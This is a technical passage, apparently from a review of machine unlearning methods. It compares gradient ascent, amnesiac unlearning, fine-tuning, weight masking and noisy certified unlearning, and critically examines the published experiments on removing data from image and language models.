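In the same ResNet-18 test, their method came within 0.4 points of the retrained model's test accuracy. The attack's success rate differed from its rate on the retrained model by 20 points, so the attack could still distinguish the method's models from retrained ones. The method did slightly better than the Fisher method and didn't need a matrix.

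### Taking back the training steps

One can also treat ascent as training in reverse. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) describes a method in which the company records every parameter update during training. When someone asks for an example to be removed, the company subtracts the updates from the batches that contained it. Mercuri and colleagues sort approximate methods by whether they use the removed data, the retained data or records from training, and this method depends on the records. For a model with 3.3 million parameters, each update takes 13 megabytes, so storing 100,000 of them takes 1.3 terabytes. Subtracting a batch's update also removes what the model learned from the other examples in the batch.

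Thudi and colleagues avoid the records by writing out the whole of training as a sum. If g_i(θ₀) is the average gradient on batch i at the initial weights θ₀, then after t steps

θ_t ≈ θ₀ − η Σ g_i(θ₀) + Σ f(i).

The terms f(i) contain Hessians. They correct for the fact that training takes each gradient at the current weights and not at θ₀. In the first sum, the order of the batches makes no difference, and an example z that appears once in each of m epochs, in batches of size b, contributes −(ηm/b)∇ℓ(z, θ₀). Single-gradient unlearning adds this back:

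θ_new = θ_t + (ηm/b)∇ℓ(z, θ₀).

This is the deletion form of the corrective update with τ = ηm/b, except that the gradient comes from the beginning of training. The training settings determine the step size, so it doesn't require a search.

The second sum also contains the removed example, and the method ignores that. Taking the example out of the largest terms alone would need t − 1 Hessian-vector products, which for batches of one example costs at least as much as training again. Thudi and colleagues instead estimate the size of the neglected part with what they call the unlearning error:

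e = η² · (‖θ_t − θ₀‖ / t) · σ · (t² − t)/2,

where σ is the average over training of the largest curvature. It is zero after a single step or on a loss without curvature, and otherwise grows with the length of training. The formula has one factor of η too many, because the sum of the gradients is about ‖θ_t − θ₀‖/η in length and not ‖θ_t − θ₀‖. That does no harm when one compares models trained at the same rate, but e is not a distance in weights. It also covers the curvature terms of all the data, not just those of the removed example.

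Because e includes the distance the weights travel, a penalty that keeps them closer to θ₀ should make removal easier. Ordinary squared-length regularisation did not consistently help. Thudi and colleagues therefore add a penalty of γ times the standard deviation of the model's output scores for each example, which discourages widely spread scores. For DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews, this lowered the distance to the comparison model from 4.35 to 0.57 and left accuracy unchanged at about 92 per cent. Image classifiers lost more accuracy. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, γ = 5 reduced e by a quarter and lowered accuracy from 77 to 73 per cent, while γ = 20 reduced e by 91 per cent but lowered accuracy to 35 per cent.

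Across 160 image-classification settings, e had correlations of about 0.9 with the distance to the comparison model, and the correlations for amnesiac unlearning were similar. So e predicts which models will end up closer after removal. The correlations don't show that the added gradient brings them closer, because a penalty that makes all weights move less also shrinks the distance between the old model and the retrained one, even without an update.

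The comparison model is also an easier target than a retrained one. Thudi and colleagues first trained on the whole dataset, usually for several epochs, then continued training with and without one particular batch. After such pretraining, the comparison model has already seen the batch it is supposed never to have seen. Their printed formula for this test also takes the gradient at the final weights, not the initial ones, which makes it ordinary gradient ascent.

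### When undoing steps and moving the optimum agree

In the mean example, with a learning rate of 0.05, the removed point, 10, contributed 0.5 to the first training step and 0.46 to the second. Subtracting both from 1.44, the weight after two steps on all the data, gives 0.48. Calculating both contributions at the initial weight means subtracting 0.5 twice, which gives 0.44. Both results are fairly close to 0.555, the weight after two steps without the 10.

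After 100 steps, the trained model is at 4 and the retrained one at 2. The contributions of the removed point now add up to 31, and subtracting them gives −27. With gradients computed at the initial weight, the result is −46. The sum is large because the removed point, 10, pulled the weight up at every step while the other points pulled it back down. Subtracting only the upward pulls leaves the downward ones in place.

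For a quadratic loss and steps on the full data, the exact difference between the retrained and the trained model after t steps is

η Σ (I − ηH_R)^(t−1−s) g_F(θ_s), where s runs from 0 to t − 1.

The power of I − ηH_R gives the share of each push that remains after the later steps. In the mean example, each later step preserves 85 per cent of a push, so the total for two steps is 0.05 × (0.85 × (−10) − 9.2) = −0.885. Adding this to 1.44 gives exactly 0.555. Amnesiac unlearning in effect treats every push as if it remained in full, which is accurate when training is short or the loss is nearly flat. The error is also limited when a classifier comes to fit the removed examples, because its later gradients on them are tiny and add little to the sum.

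As training converges, the sum approaches the Newton step, H_R⁻¹g_F. The sum has one term for each training step and is the same kind of series that Warnecke and colleagues use to approximate the inverse Hessian. On a convex quadratic loss, undoing the steps and moving the optimum therefore give the same answer after long training, provided that the reconstruction lets the effect of earlier steps fade as it did in the actual training. The corrective update with τ = η keeps only the most recent term.

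Without the fading, the two can agree only by coincidence. The gradient at the final weights, multiplied by ηt, matches the Newton step in a direction with curvature h if ηt equals 1/h. In the mean example this happens between the sixth and seventh step, but the model needs about 21 steps to come within 1 per cent of its optimum. On a non-convex loss, the factor can exceed 1 in directions of negative curvature, so early pushes grow during training and subtracting them at their original size removes too little.

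## Fine-tuning on retained data

The corrective update, the influence update and the reconstruction of training steps all need something computed from the removed data. Fine-tuning leaves those data out and continues ordinary training on the rest. From the trained parameters θ*, it repeats

θ ← θ − η∇J(θ),

where J is again the retraining objective. If it runs until the loss stops improving, it differs from retraining only in its starting point. *What Graph Unlearning Cannot Erase* (2026), a study of models for electric-vehicle charging networks, calls this a warm start of retraining. The same study also tests shorter runs of 10 to 100 epochs. It fixes these lengths in advance, because a network operator has no retrained model to compare with, and it has no theoretical bound on the distance that remains.

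At an exact optimum, the first descent step over all the retained data has the same direction as the corrective update, but later steps differ. In the mean-estimation example, where removing the 10 moves the target from 4 to 2, descent with η = 0.1 goes from 4 to 3.4, 2.98 and 2.69. Each step covers 30 per cent of the remaining distance, and the estimate is 2.06 after ten steps. Repeated ascent on the removed point also goes to 3.4 first, but it reaches 1.22 after four steps and never converges. Descent converges because the retained loss has a minimum at 2. For any strongly convex loss and a small enough learning rate, the contraction argument applies to every descent step, so fine-tuning converges to the retrained model even if the original training stopped early.

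### Why small batches hide the signal

In practice, fine-tuning uses small random batches, and the part of the gradient that comes from the removal is tiny compared with their sampling error. Suppose a company removes 500 of 50,000 examples, and each example's gradient has a length of about 1 and a roughly random direction. The 500 removed gradients add up to a vector of length about 22. At an exact optimum without a penalty, the retained gradients add up to the opposite vector, so their average has a length of only about 0.00045. The average over a random batch of 128 has a sampling error of about 0.09, almost 200 times as large.

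Reducing the error to the size of the signal would require averaging about 38,000 independent batches, or 99 epochs. A single pass that uses each example once would cancel the error exactly if the parameters stayed fixed, but they change with every batch. Even if all 500 removed gradients pointed in the same direction, the error in one batch would still be nine times the signal. The corrective update avoids this error by computing the 500 gradients directly.

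### An exact fit leaves nothing to learn

Fine-tuning on retained data may have no effect if the model has enough parameters. In *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024) study linear regression with more weights than examples, where many weight vectors fit the data exactly. They take the original model to be the shortest vector that fits all the data, and the retrained model to be the shortest that fits the retained data. The fine-tuned model is the vector closest to the original that fits the retained data, or a sample of them. The original model already fits those data, so fine-tuning leaves it unchanged, and the loss on the removed data stays at zero.

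Ding and colleagues first suppose that no feature is nonzero in both the removed and the retained examples. The retrained model gives the removed examples' features no weight, so it predicts zero for every removed example, and its loss on them is the mean of their squared labels. They then allow some features to occur in both sets. The retrained model can now make nonzero predictions for the removed examples, but the fine-tuned model still has zero loss on them, however many features the two sets share. In the earlier example with weights (1, 2), the retained input (1, 0) and the removed input (1, 1) share the first feature. Retraining gives weights (1, 0), which predict 1 for the removed example instead of its label of 3, while fine-tuning leaves the weights at (1, 2).

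This is a special case of the vanishing gradients that Block and colleagues describe, so it doesn't strictly cover image classifiers trained with cross-entropy. But when Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on data without the removed class, it still recognised more than 90 per cent of that class's training images.

*Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) attributes this resistance to stability instead. Near a minimum, random updates may keep the parameters confined or drive them away, depending on how well the gradients align within and between the retained and removed data. The paper counts confinement as failure and escape as success. The parameters do have to escape if the retrained model lies elsewhere, but they can escape in the wrong direction.

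### Masking the weights

As a remedy, Ding and colleagues set the weights used only for the removed data to zero before fine-tuning. If the removed and retained data share no features, this gives the same losses as retraining. Otherwise, they recommend keeping the shared weights, because deleting them can damage predictions on the retained data. In the example with two weights, setting the second to zero gives (1, 0), which is exactly right.

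But shared weights can also carry the removed data's influence. Suppose the retained input is (1, 1, 0) with label 2 and the removed input is (0, 1, 1) with label 4. The shortest weight vector that fits both is (0, 2, 2), and masking the third weight leaves (0, 2, 0). This still fits the retained example, so fine-tuning doesn't change it. Retraining on the retained example alone would give (1, 1, 0). For the removed input, the masked model predicts 2 and the retrained model predicts 1. This difference is half of the masked model's prediction, although Ding and colleagues treat differences of this kind as negligible.

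In a deep network, no weight corresponds to a particular input feature. Ding and colleagues therefore freeze the weights with large loss gradients on the retained data. They train the remaining weights on retained images with true labels and removed images with random wrong labels. They compare this with SalUn, an earlier method that uses the same labels but trains the weights with large gradients on the removed data. The table gives the percentage of removed images that each model misclassifies.

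| Removed data | SalUn | Masking by retained data | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random images | 2.38 | 3.24 | 5.80 |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 99.78 | 99.98 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100, random images | 27.75 | 23.53 | 24.75 |

Both methods come far closer to retraining than plain fine-tuning does. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from masking, because plain fine-tuning does not train on wrong labels, and Ding and colleagues do not test training on wrong labels without a mask.

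Wrong labels also leave errors that fine-tuning can't repair. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, analyse logistic regression with at least as many weights as examples, trained on true labels for all the retained data and random labels for the removed data. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the model's predictions become correct on the retained examples but approach 50 per cent on the removed ones, whatever a retrained model would predict. Part of this error carries over to similar new inputs. Dolgova and Stich suggest labelling the removed examples with a small network trained on the retained examples most similar to them.

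### When no amount of fine-tuning is enough

The theorem of Ding and colleagues assumes an exact fit. If training stopped earlier, the retained gradient is not zero and fine-tuning does move the weights. Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2024), in *SIFU*, show that this may not help. They also use linear regression with more features than examples. Let θ₀ be the initial weights, θ_N the weights after N steps on all the data, and X_R the matrix of retained inputs. After M further steps on the retained data, compared with M steps of retraining from θ₀,

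fine-tuned − retrained = (I − ηX_RᵀX_R)^M (θ_N − θ₀).

The printed formula leaves out the θ₀ in the last bracket, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. In any direction perpendicular to all the retained inputs, X_RᵀX_R is zero, so the matrix in front leaves the difference unchanged for every M. Fine-tuning therefore keeps whatever the removed example added in that direction. If the model with two weights had stopped at (1.2, 1.5), fine-tuning on the input (1, 0) would correct the first weight to 1 but leave the second at 1.5, whereas retraining from zero would leave the second at 0.

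Fine-tuning fails here because the retained loss is flat in the direction the weights must move to undo the removed example's effect, and the contraction argument needs curvature in that direction. The loss is convex, so poor local minima are not the cause. If the removed input is a linear combination of retained inputs, fine-tuning does converge to the retrained model. An ordinary photograph of a cat may come close to meeting this condition, but a telephone number that occurs nowhere else does not.

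Fine-tuning can also work well when the removed data has wrong labels, because correctly labelled images of the same kind contradict them. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) finds plain fine-tuning a strong method for correcting noisy labels in image classifiers. However, it compares methods by accuracy and does not test whether the wrong labels still influence the model.

### Penalties that make fine-tuning forget

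Adding a penalty on the weights addresses the counterexample by supplying the missing curvature. In the example with weights (1, 2), a squared-length penalty with λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the second weight by 0.1 per cent per step, so removing 99 per cent of it takes about 4,600 steps. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which favours sparse models, subtracts a constant 0.001 per step and brings the second weight to zero after 2,000 steps. Both penalties also pull the first weight slightly below its correct value of 1.

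If the original training had no penalty, adding one changes the target as well. Block and colleagues therefore let the penalty fade during fine-tuning. In their test with the poisoned sine curve, this lowered the median largest error after 1,000 epochs from 1.58 to 1.29.

A sparsity penalty can make a model forget more thoroughly, but it can also reduce accuracy on the retained data. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) reports a test in which such a penalty made a CIFAR-10 classifier misclassify every image of a removed class, as a retrained model does. The classifier's accuracy on the retained images fell to 92 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the retrained model.

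### Noisy fine-tuning with a guarantee

Noise makes it possible to prove something about fine-tuning on deep networks. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, first shorten the trained weight vector to length C₀ if it is longer than that. Then they repeat

θ ← θ − η[clip(g) + λθ] + noise,

where g is the gradient on a batch of retained data, clip shortens it to length C₁ if necessary, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

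The removed data affect only the starting point. After the first shortening, any two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart, and clipped gradients can drive two runs apart by at most 2ηC₁ per step. The noise hides part of the difference each time. Without the penalty, T steps give an (ε, δ) guarantee if

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) (C₀ + ηC₁T)² / (ε²T).

The right-hand side is lowest at T = C₀/(ηC₁). With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, η = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this gives 200 steps, each adding noise with a standard deviation of about 29 to every weight, although the whole weight vector starts with a length of at most 20. Adding all the noise at once would require a standard deviation of about 194. The noise from the 200 steps adds up to more than that, so spreading it out helps only if the descent steps in between repair some of the damage. Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter calculation in their experiments.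 A penalty also helps, because it shrinks the difference between starting points exponentially.

The proof does not assume that the loss is convex or smooth, and the original training can use any algorithm, but the noisy steps have to be plain gradient steps without momentum. The guarantee compares the result with the output of the same noisy steps applied to a retrained model, not with the retrained model itself, so a method that replaced all the weights with random numbers would satisfy it perfectly. Mu and Klabjan call this guarantee a weaker form of certified unlearning.

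After the noisy phase, Koloskova and colleagues fine-tune without noise to recover accuracy. They removed a random 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 from a 20,000-parameter network, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The table shows how many epochs each method needed to reach a given accuracy.

| Target accuracy | Retraining | All noise at once | Noisy steps with gradient clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
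| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

Gradient clipping takes 33 per cent fewer epochs than retraining to reach the lowest target, 44 per cent fewer to reach the middle one and 23 per cent fewer to reach the highest. When Koloskova and colleagues unlearned only the last layers of a network pretrained on public images, reaching 60 per cent on CIFAR-100 took 32 epochs instead of 34.

It is also doubtful that the saving comes from the original model. In one CIFAR-10 run, accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps and then overtook retraining within about an epoch. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that useful information survived. But with the printed settings, η = 0.01 and λ = 50, each noisy step halves the weights, so only about a billionth of their original values remains after 30 steps. The noisy phase may simply have produced a better starting point than the random weights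 used for retraining.

Dolgova and Stich give a general argument for this suspicion. The certificate fixes the number of noisy steps in advance and holds for any two starting points, including random weights. If starting from the trained weights produced a good model in far fewer steps than retraining, starting from random weights would do so almost as reliably, and the method would just be a faster way to retrain. A method with this certificate therefore can't be both accurate and much faster than the best retraining procedure.

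Noise also does more damage in larger networks. With four million weights, the noise vector is typically 2,000 times as long as the noise on one weight. Dolgova and Stich found that noisy fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 from 88 per cent to below 20, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. Their method instead adds noise to one block of directions at a time and replaces the worst-case radius C₀ with half the estimated distance between the original and the retrained model.

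In the test with a removed class, this method kept 96 per cent accuracy on the retained images and took 0.85 minutes, against 46 minutes for retraining. That time cannot include the ten pairs of training runs, with and without the removed data, used to estimate the distance. The certificate is only as reliable as this estimate, which a company could reuse for similar requests.

*Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) also reduces the noise, by treating the retained data as fixed. This is possible because unlearning only has to hide the removed data. Differential privacy has to protect every record, so its noise must be large enough for the worst possible dataset. For example, if all data are numbers between 0 and 1, and half of 1,000 retained numbers are 0 and half are 1, one additional number can move their median by 0.5. If the retained numbers are evenly spaced,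 it can move the median by only 0.0005, so the noise can be a thousand times smaller.

An audit suggests that current certificates are very cautious. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* uses attacks to estimate a lower bound on ε. For plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, this bound was above 80. For a noisy version that clips the weights, it was about zero even with a nominal ε of 100,000, which is practically no guarantee. Either the noise is much stronger than necessary or the audit misses some of the removed data's remaining influence. *SoK* (2026), a survey, notes that guarantees for non-convex models typically rely on noisy fine-tuning, and treats their use on large deep models as a goal not yet reached.

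### What each method must have access to

Fine-tuning doesn't use the removed data, so a company can delete those records immediately and fine-tune the model later. The corrective update doesn't need any retained data, but the company has to keep the removed records until it has computed their gradients.

| Method | Removed data | Retained data | Stored from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective update | All | None | Nothing |
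| Influence update | All | All or a sample, for the Hessian | An inverse Hessian can replace the retained data |
| Descent-ascent loop | All | All or a sample | Nothing |
| Fine-tuning, with or without noise | None | All or a sample | Nothing |
| Projection of Block and colleagues | None | All or a sample | Nothing |
| Amnesiac unlearning | None | None | Updates from the affected batches |
| Rewinding | None | All | Earlier parameters |

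A sample of the retained data is a poor substitute for the full set when the removal is small. In the example with 50,000 records, the average gradient over 500 retained records has a sampling error of about 0.045, or 100 times the signal. New batches would eventually average this error out, but repeated passes over the same 500 records do not, so fine-tuning moves towards the minimum for that sample. This reduces accuracy, but the certificate for noisy fine-tuning still holds because it relies on the noise and not on how well the sample represents the rest of the retained data.

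In federated learning, many clients train a shared model without sharing their data, so the central server has access to neither the removed data nor the retained data. In the method of Fraboni and colleagues, the server keeps a running bound on how much each client has changed the model. When a client leaves, the server returns to the last saved model for which that client's bound was small enough, adds noise and resumes training with the remaining clients. This requires one saved model per client and the cooperation of all remaining clients.

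If the original data are no longer available, similar data may have to replace them. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) uses surrogate data and added noise. In one unlearning test, the model was trained on USPS, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the surrogate was MNIST, another dataset of handwritten digits.

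## Measured comparisons on the same tasks

The guarantees for a single step cover convex models and a few special networks, so for most neural networks the evidence that it works is experimental. Warnecke and colleagues compared the corrective update and the influence update with retraining, fine-tuning and sharding on three tasks. They fine-tuned with one epoch of ordinary training on the whole corrected dataset, which includes the replacements as well as the retained data.

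### Removing features from linear classifiers

The first task uses logistic regression on four datasets. The spam filter is trained on 33,716 emails described by 4,902 words, and the malware detector on 49,226 Android apps described by 2,081 capabilities. The other two datasets are 48,842 census records with 81 features and 768 diabetes records with 8. Warnecke and colleagues removed whole features, such as personal names in the emails, from the first two datasets and changed feature values in the other two. The influence update left the smallest gradient residuals. The table gives average runtimes in milliseconds.

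| Method | Malware | Spam | Census | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 6,820 | 1,520 | 2,940 | 6.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,030 | 800 | 90 | 0.6 |
| Influence update | 630 | 5,420 | 30 | 0.2 |
| Corrective update | 20 | 40 | 5 | 0.1 |

For the malware data, the paper's speed-up factors do not match its runtimes, which imply a factor of about 340 for the corrective update and 11 for the influence update. For the spam filter, the paper gives a runtime of 0.04 milliseconds for the corrective update, but its speed-up factor of 38 implies 40 milliseconds.

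On the spam data, the influence update took longer than retraining because inverting a matrix for 4,902 features takes about 13 times as many operations as inverting one for 2,081. In an earlier version of the experiment, storing the inverse Hessian in advance made the influence update as fast as the corrective update. None of these savings matters much, since retraining took less than seven seconds. For such models, the corrective update is useful mainly when the retained data are no longer available.

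The earlier version also includes a much simpler method, which sets the weights of the removed features to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The table shows the spam filter's test accuracy in per cent after each removal. The original filter's accuracy was 98.34 per cent.

| Features removed | Retraining | Weights set to zero | Corrective update | Influence update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.30 | 98.25 | 98.25 | 98.29 |
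| 8 | 98.26 | 98.12 | 98.12 | 98.18 |
| 16 | 98.24 | 97.92 | 97.94 | 98.12 |
| 32 | 98.15 | 97.38 | 97.42 | 97.89 |

With 32 features removed, setting their weights to zero leaves the filter 0.77 percentage points below a retrained one. The corrective update recovers 0.04 points of that, far less than the variation between trials, while the influence update recovers 0.51. When a name is removed from the data, retraining shifts its weight to other words that occur in the same emails. The corrective update moves those weights in the right direction, but apparently not far enough. This fits the theory, which guarantees very little progress in one step when the curvature is uneven.

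The results were better for test loss, where both updates had a correlation above 0.97 with retraining. Setting the weights to zero led to larger deviations. A high correlation only means that the losses rise and fall together, so it doesn't show that the models are equally close to the retrained one.

For certified unlearning, a larger residual also lowers accuracy, because the required noise grows in proportion to it. With a penalty of strength 0.1, the spam filter's accuracy was 99.0 per cent with noise of scale 0.1, 95.9 per cent at scale 1 and 88.4 per cent at scale 10. A method that leaves residuals ten times as large can therefore lower accuracy by several points, even if its weights look nearly as good.

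Warnecke and colleagues repeated the removals on neural networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Changing up to 120 features lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point with either update. They did not measure how close these networks came to retrained ones.

### Removing a memorised telephone number

The second task is the closest to the example of the customer's telephone number. Warnecke and colleagues added a sentence with an invented telephone number to *Alice in Wonderland* and repeated it until it affected between 200 and 2,000 training examples. They then trained a network with 3.3 million parameters to predict the text one character at a time, and it completed the sentence with the number. To correct the network, they replaced the digits with a phrase of the same length, such as "taken" for a five-digit number.

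Both updates lowered the exposure to 0.2 or less at every length. Fine-tuning left it high, as the table of average exposures shows. The table's second column gives the highest exposure the definition allows, log₂ of the number of possible digit strings.

| Digits | Highest possible | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.6 | 42.6 | 38.6 |
| 10 | 33.2 | 69.1 | 31.4 |
| 15 | 49.8 | 109.1 | 49.5 |
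| 20 | 66.4 | 99.5 | 57.3 |

All four exposure values for the original model exceed the maximum that the definition allows. An exposure of 42.6 would mean that the number ranks first among nearly seven trillion candidates, but there are only 100,000 five-digit numbers. Warnecke and colleagues estimated the values from a sample (ten million strings in the 15-digit case) using the curve-fitting method of Carlini and colleagues, which can produce estimates above the true maximum. The impossible values probably mean that the number ranked first. For five digits, they could have avoided the problem by ranking all 100,000 candidates.

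The exposures near zero are also odd. For a number absent from a model's training data, exposure should average about 1.4 and round to 0.0 only about 3 per cent of the time. Yet the paper reports 0.0 for the retrained model at every length, with no variation between runs. The paper may be comparing scores from different models. Its histogram for the 15-digit case shows the original model's scores for other numbers, and marks the inserted number's score before and after the update on the same scale. If the exposures come from that histogram, any model that assigns low probability to digits in this sentence will have an exposure of about zero, even if it still assigns the inserted number a higher probability than any other number. The right comparison would use the updated model's scores for the other numbers too.

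The failure of fine-tuning doesn't depend on this, because the same mistake would have lowered its exposure too. Fine-tuning's results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 44 to 73 for the three longer numbers. Some runs probably removed the number and others didn't. Warnecke and colleagues attribute the variation to the order of the training examples and say that more epochs don't easily solve the problem.

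There is also direct evidence that the influence update did not match retraining. After the update replaced the digits with "taken", the network continued "My telephone number is" with "mad!" and other words from the book. The original network had memorized the repeated digits, so a network retrained on the corrected sentence would very likely have memorized "taken" in the same way. The update did remove the number, which may be enough for a customer who only wants it gone.

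Both updates kept accuracy close to the retrained model's, about 89 to 90 per cent, when they changed few examples. Accuracy fell as they changed more, and it fell further with the corrective update than with the influence update. Warnecke and colleagues recommend the corrective update for fewer than 1,000 affected examples. The corrective update was about a thousand times as fast as retraining. The influence update was 28 times as fast as retraining, even though it ran on an ordinary processor and the other methods ran on a graphics card. Sharding saved no time because the repeated sentence affected every shard.

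Warnecke and colleagues chose τ and the best of three phrases by exposure, the same measure they report, which favours the two updates. The choice of phrase made little difference to removal, with exposures between 0.01 and 0.3 for the three phrases in one example, but it affected accuracy more. A fairer test would use one inserted number to choose τ and the phrase, then report the results for another.

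### Correcting wrong image labels

For the third task, Warnecke and colleagues swapped labels between pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, such as cats and trucks, and trained a network with 1.8 million parameters on the altered data. The network reached 87 per cent accuracy when trained on correct labels, and the swaps lowered this by about 10 points on average.

With 2,500 wrong labels, the corrective update, the influence update and fine-tuning all restored accuracy to nearly its original level. The corrective update and fine-tuning took about 10 seconds, the influence update 20.8 seconds and retraining more than 15 minutes. With 10,000 wrong labels, a fifth of the training set, no method fully restored accuracy. Sharding had the lowest accuracy and the longest runtime, but its accuracy did not depend on the number of wrong labels because it retrained every shard on correct labels.

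To save memory, Warnecke and colleagues corrected the labels in batches of 512, each with its own update, so correcting 10,000 labels took 20 updates and the experiment did not test a single step. They could have taken a single step with the same memory by adding up the gradients of all the batches before changing any parameters. They also updated only the last, fully connected layers. Whatever the earlier layers had learned from the wrong labels stayed in the network, so no choice of τ could have reproduced a retrained network.

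Unlike with the telephone number, fine-tuning did as well here as the corrective update, because the other images contradict the wrong labels. The corrective update also saves less computation when there are many corrections. Correcting 10,000 labels takes 20,000 example gradients, compared with 50,000 for an epoch of fine-tuning.

The measure of success was accuracy on new images, which is reasonable for repairing a sabotaged classifier but can't show whether particular wrong labels still affect the network. In a further test with networks of up to 42 million parameters, still far smaller than current language models, accuracy after the updates stayed about the same and runtime grew roughly in proportion to network size.

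### Later papers often test a different method

Several later comparisons cite Warnecke and colleagues for plain fine-tuning, which was only a baseline in their paper. *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* (Di, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this, as does *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes the method as a few epochs of training on the retained data. Cai and colleagues do the same in their tests on CLIP. *AMUN* (2025) leaves the method out of its tests without retained data, stating that the method can't be adapted to them. But the corrective update needs only the removed records and their corrections, so it would suit those tests.

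In one test by Di and colleagues, the model produced by the method listed under this citation still recognised 99.3 per cent of the training images from a removed CIFAR-100 class. That method was fine-tuning, so the result is not evidence about the corrective update.

Most comparisons that include gradient ascent repeat the step many times. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* notes that NegGrad, a widely used method, consists of many gradient ascent steps.

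### Independent tests of the influence update

Later comparisons include the influence update under its own name. Di and colleagues removed a random 10 per cent of the training images from ResNet-18 classifiers. The table gives the resulting accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset and model | Removed images | Retained images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retrained | 91.9 | 100.0 | 91.6 |
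| CIFAR-10, influence update | 82.5 | 83.3 | 78.1 |
| CIFAR-100, retrained | 70.5 | 100.0 | 70.5 |
| CIFAR-100, influence update | 84.3 | 84.7 | 62.2 |

The influence update made both classifiers less accurate. On CIFAR-100, it affected removed and retained images almost equally, so the loss of accuracy was not specific to the removed images. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet, test accuracy fell to 23 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the retrained model.

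When Di and colleagues used the same method to remove a whole CIFAR-100 class, the classifier kept its accuracy on the retained images but still recognised 98 per cent of the removed ones, while a retrained model recognised none. The step was apparently much too small here and much too large in the previous case. In theory the Hessian sets the right size, but in a deep network the result depends on damping and other approximations.

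Liu, Zhang and colleagues found similar damage when they removed a random 20 per cent of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18 that they had first pruned by deleting its smallest weights. The influence update took 34 seconds, compared with 934 for retraining, but test accuracy was only 42 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the retrained model. *SOUL* (2024) notes that researchers have used one-shot influence updates only on vision tasks and small models, and that even for vision they are not among the best methods.

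These results look much worse than those of Warnecke and colleagues, but the tasks differ. Warnecke and colleagues corrected labels, worked in small batches and changed only the last layers. The later tests deleted 5,000 to 10,000 CIFAR images, which is a large change for a method based on tiny ones. They are therefore weak evidence of how the influence update would handle a few leaked records.

Di and colleagues also prove that gradient ascent can end further from the retrained model than it started. Their theorem approximates the result of fully optimising the loss with the removed data subtracted, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee for small steps on convex losses. The approximation multiplies the gradient of the removed data by the inverse Hessian of the retained data, which is the Newton step for deletion and can overshoot.

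### When a higher accuracy than retraining is a warning

*Beyond Uniform Deletion* (He, Yang and Chang, 2025) compares a weighted Newton step with the ordinary one, with influence and ascent methods, and with retraining. The weighted method first estimates each training example's value, for instance by how much test performance drops without it. An example that harms the model gets a weight of 1 in the update, one with no effect on performance gets 0, and a useful one gets a reduced weight that depends on its value. The paper reports that the weighted step gives better predictions than both the standard methods and retraining.

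If the goal is to match retraining, an update that beats it has failed, even though the result is better for someone who only wants the best classifier. Reducing the weights is meant to keep part of what the model learned from useful records, although their owners asked for removal. Examples with a weight of 0 contribute nothing to the update. In the illustration by He and colleagues, a linear classifier trained on 35 points, most points have zero value. A telephone number would probably have zero value too, because knowing it doesn't help to predict anything else, so the weighted step would leave it in the model. Added noise could still hide the number, but the weighted step would not contribute to that.

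### One step against ten on CLIP

Cai and colleagues ran the closest later test of a single gradient step, removing a celebrity from CLIP by changing one layer. They compared this step with fine-tuning on retained data and with ten iterations of ascent or descent-ascent. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Learning rate | Removed person | ImageNet | 100 celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
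| Original model | – | 73.1 | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.000001 | 66.1 | 60.4 | 60.7 |
| Ascent, ten iterations | 0.000001 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 24.9 |
| Ascent, ten iterations | 0.0000001 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
| Descent-ascent, ten iterations | 0.0000001 | 2.7 | 60.1 | 55.2 |
| One step on one layer | Searched | 0.0 | 60.0 | 58.3 |

The single step suppresses the name as completely as repeated ascent and harms recognition of other celebrities less. It needs only one pass over the removed data and the sample of retained data. Cai and colleagues conclude that recomputing the gradient offers no advantage here and that the repeated methods have to stop early to avoid damage.

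However, the methods differ in more than the number of steps. A search over ten values set the size of the single step, while the repeated methods used two fixed learning rates. Reducing the rate to a tenth more than doubled ascent's accuracy on the 100 celebrities, so a finer search might close much of the remaining gap. The search also used 5 per cent of the test set, which gives the single step a small additional advantage. The single step also changes only one layer, and the choice of layer may explain the result better than the number of steps. Taking ten small steps on the same layer, with an equally careful search, would distinguish between these two explanations.

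### The choice of layers

A step's success also seems to depend on which parameters it changes. *A More Practical Approach to Machine Unlearning* (2024) tested gradient ascent on GPT-2, an early language model. Gradients from the first epoch worked better than those from several epochs. The layer that turns words into vectors was crucial for removal, while gradients from layers 11 and 12, near the output, had no effect. Warnecke and colleagues restored an image classifier by changing only its last layers, but that approach may not carry over to language models.

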